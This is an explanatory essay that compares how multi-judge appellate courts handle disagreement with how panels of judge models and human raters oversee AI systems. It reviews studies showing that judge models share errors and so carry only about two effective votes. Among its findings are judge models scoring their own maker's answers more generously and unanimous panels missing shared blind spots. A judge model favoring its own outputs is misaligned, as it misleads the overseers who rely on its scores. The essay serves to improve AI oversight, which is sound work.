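# What Appellate Courts Teach About Disagreement Among AI Overseers

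## How courts with several judges decide, and where AI systems have several overseers

An appellate court reviews the decisions of lower courts. One judge usually runs a trial, but a group of judges hears an appeal. In the United States, three judges hear nearly all cases before the federal courts of appeals, and nine justices sit on the Supreme Court. Members of the group often disagree, and long-settled rules determine who speaks first, how many votes decide a case, who writes down the reasons, and what a judge on the losing side may publish.

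People who build and test artificial intelligence face a similar problem. An AI system may have several overseers, meaning people or models whose judgment helps approve, score, correct or train it. Some overseers are judge models, which are language models asked to evaluate another system's output or conduct. Like three appellate judges, overseers form a panel when their votes are combined into one decision. They also disagree, and whoever runs the panel has to decide how to handle the disagreement. Appellate procedure is an obvious source of ideas, since courts have tried many arrangements and written down how they work.

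### One appeal, from the briefs to the full court

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit hears federal appeals from Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands. It publishes its internal rules, which makes it a convenient court to follow through an example case, Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence. Ross, a legal-research startup that has since closed, built an AI search tool using material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. A federal trial court in Delaware found that Ross had infringed copyright, and Ross appealed.

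An appeal starts with written briefs. The losing side argues that the trial court made an error and that the appeals court should reverse. The winning side replies that the decision was right, or that any error was too small to matter, as U.S. Courts' *Appeals* explains. Under the Third Circuit's *Internal Operating Procedures* (2018), the clerk generally assigns a fully briefed case to three judges at random. They get at least four weeks with the papers, and each should have read them by eleven days before the sitting begins.

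The court hears oral argument if any of the three judges wants it, usually for fifteen minutes a side. Judges tend to skip it when an earlier decision plainly controls the case, and to ask for it when the issue is new or when one of them has a question for the lawyers. Ross's case raised a new issue, and at the argument in June 2026 the judges kept asking Ross's lawyer how the product differed from Westlaw, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Asks How Legal Tech AI Tool Differed From Westlaw*.

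Then the three judges confer and give tentative views and votes, the most junior judge first. The presiding judge picks someone to write the opinion of the court, unless the presiding judge is in the minority, in which case the ranking judge of the majority picks. Votes can still change, and the author may reach a different view while drafting and put it in the draft. Colleagues may ask for changes but must supply the wording they want. Once one colleague approves, the draft has two votes out of three and becomes the proposed opinion of the court. If both colleagues reject it, another judge takes over.

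The third judge can join the opinion or write separately. A concurrence is a separate opinion that agrees with the result, often for different reasons. A dissent is a vote against the result, with or without an opinion explaining it. The Third Circuit gives the third judge 45 days to write a concurrence or dissent, and considers the opinions complete only after each judge has had a chance to revise in reply to the others.

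Before a precedential opinion comes out, the draft also goes to every other active judge of the court. They have eight days (ten in August) to say whether they want the case heard en banc, meaning by the full court. The court counts a judge who doesn't respond as voting no, but counts a judge who has written a dissent as voting for rehearing unless that judge says otherwise in writing.

After publication the loser can petition too. Two votes on the panel reopen the case before the same three judges. A majority of the active judges who are free to take part can send it to the full court and set the panel's opinion aside. This hardly ever happens. The Third Circuit warns litigants that full-court rehearing is "not favored", and CA3blog's *Third Circuit en banc procedure* puts the rate at roughly one case in a thousand. The court reserves it for keeping its decisions uniform and for questions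 of exceptional importance. (Anyone looking up the federal rule should know that the 2018 procedures cite it as Rule 35. Amendments that took effect in December 2024 moved its contents into Rule 40, as Girdley (2025), in *Navigating Recent Changes to Sixth Circuit Rules and Procedures*, explains.)

A rate of one in a thousand probably understates how much the full court matters in big cases. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full federal appeals court in Washington reversed panel rulings that had sided with the executive branch. Based on these cases, Morse expects the full court to rehear the AI company Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it.

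In September 2026 the panel affirmed the trial court's ruling against Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first U.S. appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use of copyrighted material. Ross then asked the full court to review the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*).

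### What a decision binds, and what courts want from it

An appeal produces a judgment and a holding, which are easy to confuse. The judgment is the order that settles who wins, and it binds the parties. The holding is the part of the decision that binds later courts. In the Third Circuit, only the full court, not a later panel, can overrule the holding of a precedential opinion. The judgment means that Ross, a company that no longer operates, lost to Thomson Reuters. Companies that train models on other people's text have a large stake in the holding, though none in the judgment.

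A court can issue a judgment without a holding. When the Supreme Court splits evenly, the lower court's decision stands and binds the parties but sets no precedent for other cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Decisions Without a Majority* (2026). The Third Circuit deliberately issues some opinions that are not precedential, and a majority of the panel normally decides which ones are. The court says it does not treat the others as binding because they do not circulate to the full court before filing. An opinion therefore binds every judge only if every active judge had a chance to object to it. When all three judges on a panel agree and the case offers no guidance for others, they may issue an order without an opinion.

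Most of this machinery serves one of three aims: correct results, guidance that other people can use, and acceptance by those who lose.

On correctness the classic treatment is by two law professors, Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*. They begin with a distinction between two kinds of group vote. A parent lets three children vote on whether to see a film or play miniature golf. The vote is there to reflect what the children want, and no child can be wrong. Three stewards at a racetrack vote on whether one jockey improperly cut off another. That question has an answer outside the stewards' heads, so if they disagree, at least one of them is mistaken, and the disagreement gives each a reason to think again. Kornhauser and Sager put courts with the stewards. On that view, if individual judges are reasonably good at the job, adding judges should improve the decisions. (How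 much it improves them depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes.)

Guidance is harder to get from a group than from one person. Kornhauser and Sager argue that if each judge is consistent from case to case, the court will be too. But coherence in each judge's views does not guarantee a coherent court, because that also depends on whether the judges share an idea of what makes the law coherent. The Third Circuit's rules on binding panels and full-court review exist largely to keep different panels from developing the law in conflicting ways.

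As for acceptance, a litigant who is assigned judges by lot, reads their reasons and can ask more judges to review the decision has less reason to say that somebody fixed the result. Because the panel had given its reasons, Ross could accuse it of asking the wrong questions. The aims can also conflict, since a phrase that an opinion's author adds to win over a second judge may make the rule less clear for everyone who has to follow it.

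### Where AI systems have several overseers today

Panels of judge models are easiest to find in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2026) tests how well language models handle a legal consultation. The model under test interviews a simulated client for up to ten turns and then writes a legal memo. Three judge models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) score the work, partly against rubrics, or lists of criteria, written by legal experts. If a judge comes from the same company as the model under test, it sits out. The researchers call this recusal, as courts do. They take the median of the three scores, or the mean of two after a recusal.

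Recusal removes one obvious source of bias, but it also means that different sets of judges score different models. The five top-ranked models in Zhang and colleagues' results all come from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so only two judges scored each of them, and not always the same two. All three judges scored Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, a Chinese model in sixth place. A harsh judge can lower the scores of every company's models except its own maker's.

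That worry has some basis. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project, uses judge models from the same three companies and reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was stricter than the other two. The benchmark tests how well AI products understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Experts break each reference answer into small claims, 5,414 of them for the harder set of 120 questions. Each judge votes yes or no on whether the product's answer contains the claim, and two votes out of three decide. Judges are not recused from scoring their own maker's product, so each of the three products on the leaderboard has one judge from the company that made it.

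Shaik and colleagues also found that any two of the judges reached the full panel's verdict on 78 to 89 percent of claims, so the missing judge made a difference on the rest. When the researchers ran the same panel again on the same answers, a product's total score varied by a standard deviation of under 0.2 percentage points. This suggests that the leaderboard is stable, but it doesn't show that the judges are right. Single verdicts may also be less stable than the total, because flips in opposite directions cancel out over thousands of claims.

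Groups of human raters produce much of the data that developers use to train models. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank a model's answers, then trained the model towards the answers they ranked higher. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. To save money, though, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each. Most comparisons therefore had no panel, and the data does not show where a second rater would have disagreed.

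Rating of this kind also blurs Kornhauser and Sager's distinction between judgment and preference. A single ranking mixes a judgment about whether an answer is true with something closer to a preference about whether its tone is pleasant. The rankings affect the model's later answers, somewhat as a holding affects later cases, but nobody has written down a rule.

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Whoever deploys such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One refusal is enough to block action, so disagreement favors the person the software picked out. EU or national law can lift the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider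 it disproportionate, and many of these systems would probably be used in those fields. The rule was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment has postponed the duties for this class of high-risk system to December 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

### The existing comparison between judging and alignment

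Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that judging has the same structure as alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act on human values and instructions. A judge finds the pattern in earlier decisions and extends it to a new case. A language model does something similar with its training data when it responds to a prompt. Often several extensions fit the earlier decisions or data equally well. A judge then chooses among them by considering things such as justice or policy. For a model, developers have usually added further training to instill principles that guide the choice.

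Caputo then pairs two legal theories with two alignment methods. Ronald Dworkin held that a judge should keep only the readings that fit past decisions, then choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Caputo matches "fit" with pretraining, the model's initial training on a large body of text, and the moral choice with Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model grades outputs against written principles and the grades are used in training. Cass Sunstein puts more trust in reasoning from case to case, because people who disagree about theory can often agree on an outcome. Caputo matches this view with case-based reasoning, in which researchers take a starting case, have a language model vary one feature of it, such as the user's age, and ask people what the rule should be in each version.

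One practical proposal that follows is to show hard cases to people who have chosen different principles. Where they pick the same outcome, developers could treat that outcome as fixed without settling which principles are right. Caputo also admits that the analogy is loose in places. Dworkin's judge rejects readings that rest on no principle of justice, while pretraining takes in nearly everything.

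Caputo's judge sits alone, which is a problem for somebody designing a panel. Kornhauser and Sager complained in 1986 that theories of adjudication treated judging as a solitary act, and work on AI still tends to treat it that way. In Caputo's account, the model that resembles a judge is also, for the most part, the one answering the user. Caputo discusses models that oversee other models mainly as a concern, because developers then have two systems to align and can see one of them only through the other.

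Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey the wider field in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* and describe three uses of law: as a source of rules for AI systems to obey, as a source of methods for interpreting rules, and as a blueprint for making AI systems reliable and trustworthy. Borrowing procedures from judicial panels would fall under the third use. But Kolt and colleagues trace the advantages of law mainly to its public legitimacy, and they contrast the open, accountable processes that ideally produce law with alignment policies that companies write for themselves. A company could easily copy a court's voting rule without reproducing that public process.

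### How a judge model differs from a judge

A developer can run a thousand copies of a judge model, while a court cannot copy a judge. The copies tend to share their mistakes, so a thousand votes may carry little more information than one. Still, a developer can collect far more votes than a court can. Shaik and colleagues used three judges to grade three products nine times each on 5,414 claims, which comes to about 440,000 votes. The Third Circuit allows its judges four weeks just to read the papers for a sitting.

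A developer can also put the same question to the same judge model again. To find out how noisy its panel was, the Microsoft team in effect had the same judges rehear cases three times with no memory of the earlier hearings, which no court could do. But someone who dislikes a judge model's verdict can also rerun it, reword the question or swap in another model, and outsiders may never learn that there was a dissent. A human judge may change a vote between the conference and the filing of the opinion, but the litigants get one final decision, and the Third Circuit's clerk tells their lawyers who the judges are at least ten days before the sitting. Developers can choose to be open about AI panels too. Shaik and colleagues kept their panel fixed and published the judges' names and instructions.

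Federal appeals judges have life tenure, and litigants can neither choose nor dismiss them. Judge models have no such protection, because whoever sets up a panel of them picks the members, writes their instructions and can replace any of them at any time. The models also have no duty to follow earlier decisions unless someone writes those decisions into their instructions. In the Microsoft benchmark, the judges assess each claim separately, regardless of what they decided about the previous one, whereas three judges of the Third Circuit must follow an earlier panel's holding even if all three think it wrong.

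## Choosing the panel: how many independent opinions it holds

Three judges cost about three times as much as one. The usual mathematical argument for paying for the extra judges comes from the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet, who in 1785 studied groups that vote on a question with a right answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, if voters are each right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, the majority gets more accurate as the group grows, and approaches certainty.

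If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time, all three are right in 51.2 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Exactly two are right in another 38.4 percent, because any one of the three can be the judge who errs, and each of those outcomes has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2. The majority is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time. With five such judges the figure rises to 94.2 percent, and with nine to 98.0 percent. The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than a single judge when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each of three judges is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 percent of the time.

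All of this depends on independence. Suppose three judges hear the same ten cases and each gets eight right. If their six mistakes fall on six different cases, the majority is right every time. If all three err on the same two cases, the majority gets eight right, no better than a single judge. The majority can also do worse than any of its members. If the first and second judges err together on one case, the first and third on another, and the second and third on a third, each judge still makes only two mistakes, but the majority gets three cases wrong.

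### Nine judge models, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far a real panel of judge models falls short of Condorcet's ideal. The panel had nine models from seven families, with two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. On two of the three main datasets, MNLI and SNLI, each model read a pair of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. People disagree, for example, about whether "the man is performing for an audience" follows from "a man is playing guitar on a stage." On the third, AlphaNLI, the models picked the better of two explanations for a pair of observations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset, each labeled by 100 people, and counted the most common label as the right answer.

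For each pair of judges, Kohli then calculated the correlation between their errors, written φ (phi). It is 0 if knowing where one judge errs is no help in guessing where the other does, and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The average over all 36 pairs on MNLI was 0.391. To turn this into a number of votes, Kohli borrowed a formula from survey research, where interviewing five people from one household is worth less than interviewing five strangers:

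effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges. With nine judges, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, so the formula gives 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. By this measure, nine judges carry about as much information as two fully independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the result approaches a limit of 1/φ, which is 2.56 here. The first five judges already provide almost 2.

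The effective number of votes measures how redundant a panel's judges are, not how accurate the panel is. In the ten-case example, the panel whose judges all err together has one effective vote and gets eight cases right. The panel whose judges err in pairs has 1.7 effective votes (φ = 0.375) but gets only seven right. Anyone who relies on a panel needs to know both its effective number of votes and its accuracy.

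Kohli therefore estimated how accurate the same judges would be if they erred independently. Kohli tabulated how often each judge gave each label when a given label was correct, with separate tables for items on which people disagreed a little, somewhat or a lot. A simulation then drew the nine votes independently from those tables, 10,000 times per item. The results below include RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two chatbot answers.

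| Dataset | Effective votes | Real panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the real panel scored 22 points lower than the simulated one. It beat its best member by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. On the other three tests, the best judge alone did better than all nine together.

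The 22 points probably overestimate the gain achievable in practice. The simulation accounts for shared difficulty only where human disagreement reveals it, and some items may be hard for every competent judge for other reasons. The answer key is also debatable in places. All nine judges missed 51 of the MNLI items, and 36 of those came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, since the panel had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed. People find the same items hard too. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, so a human panel also loses about half its nominal size.

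### Why unanimity is weak evidence

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1 percent. Kohli calculates that unanimous verdicts from independent judges of the same quality would be wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Judges who share a blind spot agree as readily on the items it affects as on any others, so their agreement can't reveal it.

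Suppose two fully independent judges were each right 68 percent of the time, roughly the average for this panel, and were equally likely to choose either wrong label when they erred. When they agreed, they would be right about 90 percent of the time. Nine matching votes from Kohli's panel deserve about as much trust as matching votes from these two judges.

Agreement among the judges still carries some information. Accuracy fell to 63.1 percent on items where at least one judge disagreed, so it would be sensible to send those items to a person. But it would be dangerous to skip human review whenever all the judges agree. On MNLI, that would have let through one mistake in every eleven unanimous verdicts.

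Reweighting the judges' votes closed little of the gap between the real and simulated panels. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised the MNLI score from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. The Dawid-Skene method, a 1979 technique that estimates each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone, lowered it to 70.7. Across the four tests, these two methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap. Weights that accounted for correlations between judges closed 21 percent of it on RewardBench but made results on AlphaNLI worse. Reweighting can't help much when the judges with most of the weight tend to be wrong on the same items.

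Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel. That would be too strong as a claim about accuracy, because a scheme that gave the best judge all the weight would have gained 6.5 points on SNLI, though using it requires knowing which judge is best.

### What a panel is still good for

Panels had looked much better two years earlier. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, then the usual choice for a single judge. It measured agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On one set of factual questions, the panel scored 0.763 and GPT-4 0.627. The panel also cost seven to eight times less to run.

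These results are compatible with Kohli's because the comparison was different. Verga and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a panel beats GPT-4, the judge people typically used, which happened to be poor at this task. GPT-4 seems to have reasoned too much about a matching exercise, since telling it not to "overthink" raised its score to 0.725. The panel's lead over its best member was much smaller. Haiku alone scored 0.749 on the same questions, and on another set it beat the panel by 0.873 to 0.867.

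A panel partly protects against picking the wrong judge. In Kohli's tests, a small Alibaba model, Qwen3-32B, was the best judge on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI. A developer who had chosen a judge on one dataset would have picked the wrong one for the other. A panel can also dilute a judge's favoritism toward its own answers. On one test, Verga and colleagues found that a judge model's answers got their most generous score, relative to human graders, when that model judged them itself. On another, they measured the gap between each judge's scores and human scores across the models under test. The standard deviation of that gap was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge.

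### Whether a more varied panel helps

Picking judges from different companies reduces shared mistakes less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

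Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models built on the same base architecture. But accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than company. This is a problem for anyone who assembles a panel the natural way, by taking the best model from each company.

Kohli tried keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families, which reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a family (0.436 on average) than across families (0.389), and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

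An outsider also cannot reliably choose models by training data, because companies rarely disclose it in full. Kim and colleagues found one model from Google and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both missed. They knew of no public statement linking the two.

Changing the instructions is the easiest option, but so far it has helped the least. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left Kohli's panel between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number slightly, to 1.94. These tests changed the instructions for all nine judges at once, so they don't rule out a benefit from having one judge check facts and another look for unsafe advice. Those judges would be answering different questions, and a simple majority would no longer be the right way to combine their answers.

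Kohli's judges are also old models now. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the exercise in September with 32 newer models from ten companies. By the same formula, these judges, which included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on the same three kinds of task. A different set of 32 had 1.68 when judging whether online comments were toxic, a task closer to what overseers do in practice.

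The number of independent opinions a panel holds depends on what one wants from the panel. Li and colleagues also compared the split among the 32 judges with the split among 100 people, and found that the judges matched it about as well as two to four people chosen at random would. A third measure, of how varied the judges' departures from human opinion are, gave a count of 4.2 to 6.5. A developer who mainly wants to know how divided the public would be on a question might do better to ask five people.

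Li and colleagues did find a way to choose better panels. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them with lower-ranked models whose mistakes overlapped less with the rest. In every case they could raise the variety measure, by between 24.8 and 56 percent, and gain a little accuracy, between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points. On SNLI the best five-judge panel by this method dropped the top-ranked judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and took in DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked last of 32. But Li and colleagues tested these panels on the same items they had used to choose them, so some of the gain may vanish on new ones. (Weak judges may also be worth keeping for the sake of their disagreements, which is a different reason from accuracy.)

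### Mixed panels in court

Nobody can calculate φ for a court of appeals, because there is no answer key. Researchers instead use the party of the president who appointed a judge as a crude stand-in for the judge's outlook. Federal courts generally assign judges to cases at random, so researchers can compare how panels with different mixes of appointees decide similar cases.

Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, collected 4,958 published decisions by three-judge panels, mostly in politically contested areas such as affirmative action, sex discrimination and environmental regulation. Democratic appointees cast a liberal vote 51 percent of the time and Republican appointees 38 percent. The party of a judge's colleagues mattered as much as the judge's own. In the areas where party made a difference, Republican appointees sitting with two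 Democratic appointees voted liberally 44 percent of the time, and Democratic appointees sitting with two Republican appointees did so 45 percent of the time, so the difference between the parties disappeared.

The effect on litigants was large. Panels of three Republican appointees reached a liberal result in 34 percent of cases. The figure was 39 percent with one Democratic appointee, 50 percent with two, and 61 percent with three. If judges had voted independently at their party's average rate, all-Republican and all-Democratic panels would have reached liberal results in about 32 and 51 percent of cases. The actual gap was wider, which suggests that like-minded judges push one another further in the direction they already lean.

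The exceptions included criminal appeals, where party made no difference, and abortion and death-penalty cases, where judges followed their own leanings whoever their colleagues were. Cohen (2025), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, later found that panel composition has a much broader influence. In about 640,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020, composition was associated with outcomes in case types that make up about 90 percent of the total.

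A shift in votes doesn't show which panels decide better. *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (Cross and Tiller, 1998) came closer to that question by checking whether panels followed a rule. It used cases from the federal appeals court in Washington that cited *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision. *Chevron* required courts to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute (the Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024). When accepting the agency's reading meant a result that the panel's majority would probably dislike, panels with judges from both parties accepted it 62 percent of the time (47 of 76), and panels with judges from one party accepted it 33 percent of the time (7 of 21).

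The smaller group had only 21 cases, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Courts may also have had good legal reasons to reject an agency's reading, because *Chevron* never required them to accept every one. Still, the difference needs explaining, since two judges can outvote the third whatever party the third belongs to. Cross and Tiller call the judge from the other party a whistleblower, who can point out that the majority is ignoring the law and threaten to say so in a dissent. They doubt that fear of reversal is the main reason this works, because the Supreme Court reviews so few cases. They think it more likely that the colleague makes the majority notice a bias it hadn't recognized. Other scholars dispute this account, and Linkous and Tiller defend it in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine* against a critic who favors a different strategic explanation.

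Hu, in *Broadening Diversity on the Bench*, found that a judge's gender, race or past work as a prosecutor had no significant effect on that judge's own votes but could change how the other two judges on the panel voted.

Most AI panels have no such channel. Kohli's nine judges and the three in the Microsoft benchmark voted without seeing one another's answers. A lone judge model that spots a problem loses the vote. But appellate judges confer and exchange drafts, which lets one judge change a result even when outnumbered, though it also lets the majority pressure a doubter into giving in. A developer who mixes judge models and then only counts their votes shouldn't expect the benefit that Cross and Tiller describe.

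### Drawing judges by lot and choosing them by hand

Random assignment stops anyone from picking a panel to get a particular result, but it doesn't guarantee a balanced one. On a court of twelve judges divided evenly between two parties, 18 percent of three-judge panels drawn by lot would come entirely from one party. Courts accept this because the alternative is to trust someone to choose the panels.

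AI developers can choose their judges, so they can build a mixed panel on purpose, but they can also try several panels and keep the one that rates their product highest. Publishing a pool of judges that have passed a test of accuracy and overlap, then drawing three at random for each item, would combine some of the benefits of deliberate choice and random assignment. The same three judges should assess every product on a given item, or differences between panels will look like differences between products.

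Recusal deals with a narrower problem. Zhang and colleagues apply it to judge models from the same company as the model under test, and there is evidence for this rule. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one supplying the answers, often most for models from its own company. Human judges may have a similar weakness. *Judges Judging Judges*, by Cohen and Dehejia, reports that in precedential cases, panels of Democratic appointees were 6.9 percentage points more likely to reverse a Republican trial judge than a Democratic one. For panels of Republican appointees, the gap was 3.6 points in the opposite direction.

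But the grading error that Kim and colleagues found comes from the judge's own mistakes, not from loyalty. A judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer correct whichever model gives it, and will mark down a better model for answering correctly. Excluding the judge built by the model's own maker doesn't help if the remaining judges make the same mistake. A sensible recusal rule for models would consider the measured overlap in their errors as well as who made them.

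### Measuring a panel before relying on it

On tasks that have right answers, a developer can measure the overlap directly, which a court can't do. The procedure below is mostly Kohli's method.

1. Collect at least 300 items from the task the panel will actually judge, with answers that people have checked. Kohli's estimate settled down at 200 to 300 items and became much more precise by 500. Easy tasks need more, because judges who are wrong 5 percent of the time make only 15 mistakes each in 300 items. Avoid answer keys that other language models wrote, since the judges may share those models' mistakes.

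2. Run every judge separately on every item, with the prompt and settings it will have in use, and mark each verdict right or wrong.

3. For each pair of judges, take the share of items both got wrong, subtract the share expected by chance (one judge's error rate times the other's), and divide by √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)), where p and q are the two error rates. The result is φ. If two judges each miss 60 of 300 items and both miss 30 of the same ones, φ is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.375.

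4. Average φ over all pairs and put it into the formula. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the items to see how uncertain the answer is. Kohli advises caution if the effective number of votes is less than half the number of judges. For a panel of three, that means an average φ above 0.5. Look at the individual pairs as well, because an average can hide two judges that are near copies.

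5. Compare the panel's accuracy with that of its best member, and check how often unanimous verdicts are wrong. If the best judge wins, use it alone or change the panel.

6. Remove each judge in turn and see what happens. In Kohli's panel, six of the nine removals raised accuracy on MNLI, and dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points. Confirm any change on items that played no part in the choice, and measure again whenever a model, a prompt or the task changes.

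## Whether overseers should confer before they vote

A panel's members can vote without seeing one another's answers, discuss the case and then vote, or do both in turn. The first option protects whatever independence the panel has. Discussion reduces that independence, but it allows for the possibility that a member who has noticed something may tell the rest.

Conferring before a vote can make a panel much less accurate or much more accurate. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and two of them adopt the view of whoever speaks first, the panel is right 80 percent of the time, instead of the 89.6 percent that independent votes would give. But if only one of the three has read the page of the file that settles the case, a sealed vote will probably go two to one against that judge, and a few minutes of conversation would fix the error.

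Appellate judges confer, and they cast even their first, tentative votes in front of one another. In the Third Circuit, the most junior judge votes first, which presumably makes it harder for senior judges to sway their junior colleagues, but the second and third judges still know how those before them voted.

### A judge's case for talking

Edwards (2003) draws on 23 years on the federal appeals court in Washington to defend this practice in *The Effects of Collegiality on Judicial Decision Making*. Edwards uses "collegiality" to mean that judges, whether or not they are friends, share an interest in getting the law right and are willing to persuade one another and be persuaded.

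When Edwards joined the court in 1980, it was split into ideological camps. One of the liberal judges greeted him and asked, "Can I count on your vote?" Judges in those years disliked comments on their drafts and clung to their first impressions. Edwards says they later came to welcome comments. A judge who had practiced labor law or energy law shared that knowledge with the others, and colleagues caught ambiguities in a draft that might otherwise have led to a separate opinion.

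Edwards's main example is the Microsoft antitrust appeal of 2001. Seven judges with very different politics deliberated for months and then issued a unanimous, unsigned opinion of 125 pages. *The Washington Post* had suggested that the result would depend on which judges heard the case.

Some legal scholars worry that judges who like and depend on one another will avoid disagreeing, and may even defer to a colleague because that colleague deferred to them in an earlier case. Edwards responds with research in social psychology, which suggests that people hide unusual opinions mostly among strangers, where they are anxious about being accepted, and so familiarity makes it easier to disagree. Edwards adds that when a judge on a collegial court does dissent, the dissent is sharper because colleagues have helped the judge work out exactly what is wrong with the majority's position.

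Edwards has seen deliberations that scholars can't, but the same confidentiality keeps readers from checking the account. Readers can see that all seven judges joined the Microsoft opinion, but not who changed whose mind or whether anyone gave up. The reply about familiarity also barely applies to judge models, which have no shared history unless someone writes one into their instructions.

### Why so few judges dissent

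Dissent is rare on these courts. In *Collegial Decision-Making in the US Courts of Appeals*, Edwards (2020) reports that 1.3 percent of more than 172,000 decisions between 2011 and 2016 included a dissent. The rate was 10 percent among published decisions, which tend to be harder, and 56 percent on the Supreme Court.

Edwards attributes these numbers to successful deliberation. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011), in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, offer a less flattering explanation called dissent aversion, in which a judge who disagrees with the majority sometimes votes with it anyway because the burdens of dissenting outweigh the benefits.

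The dissenter has to write an opinion that nobody assigned. The majority's author then has to answer it, which adds about 1,400 words to an opinion that would otherwise average around 3,400. That author may also be less willing to do the dissenter a favor later. The reward is usually small. Epstein and colleagues traced 80 dissents for about 20 years and found that later opinions in the same circuit cited only eight of them. The main exception is that a dissent raises the chance of Supreme Court review from 1.7 to 9.0 percent.

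Larger panels produce more dissents even if everyone is equally outspoken, so the comparison with the Supreme Court needs an adjustment. Epstein and colleagues use this formula:

chance of at least one dissent = d × [1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ]

Here n is the number of judges, p is the chance that each one favors the party bringing the appeal, and d is the chance that a judge who disagrees will say so. If p is 0.7, the part in brackets is 0.63 for three judges and 0.96 for nine. Panel size alone would then make dissents about one and a half times as common on the Supreme Court as on the appeals courts. In Epstein and colleagues' samples, dissents were about eight times as common, appearing in 62 percent of Supreme Court cases and 7.8 percent of published appeals decisions.

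That gap doesn't prove that appeals judges are withholding dissents, because the Supreme Court picks hard cases, while the appeals courts have to take easy ones too. If each of three judges would favor the same side 97 percent of the time, the formula gives dissents in about 9 percent of cases, even if no judge is reluctant to dissent.

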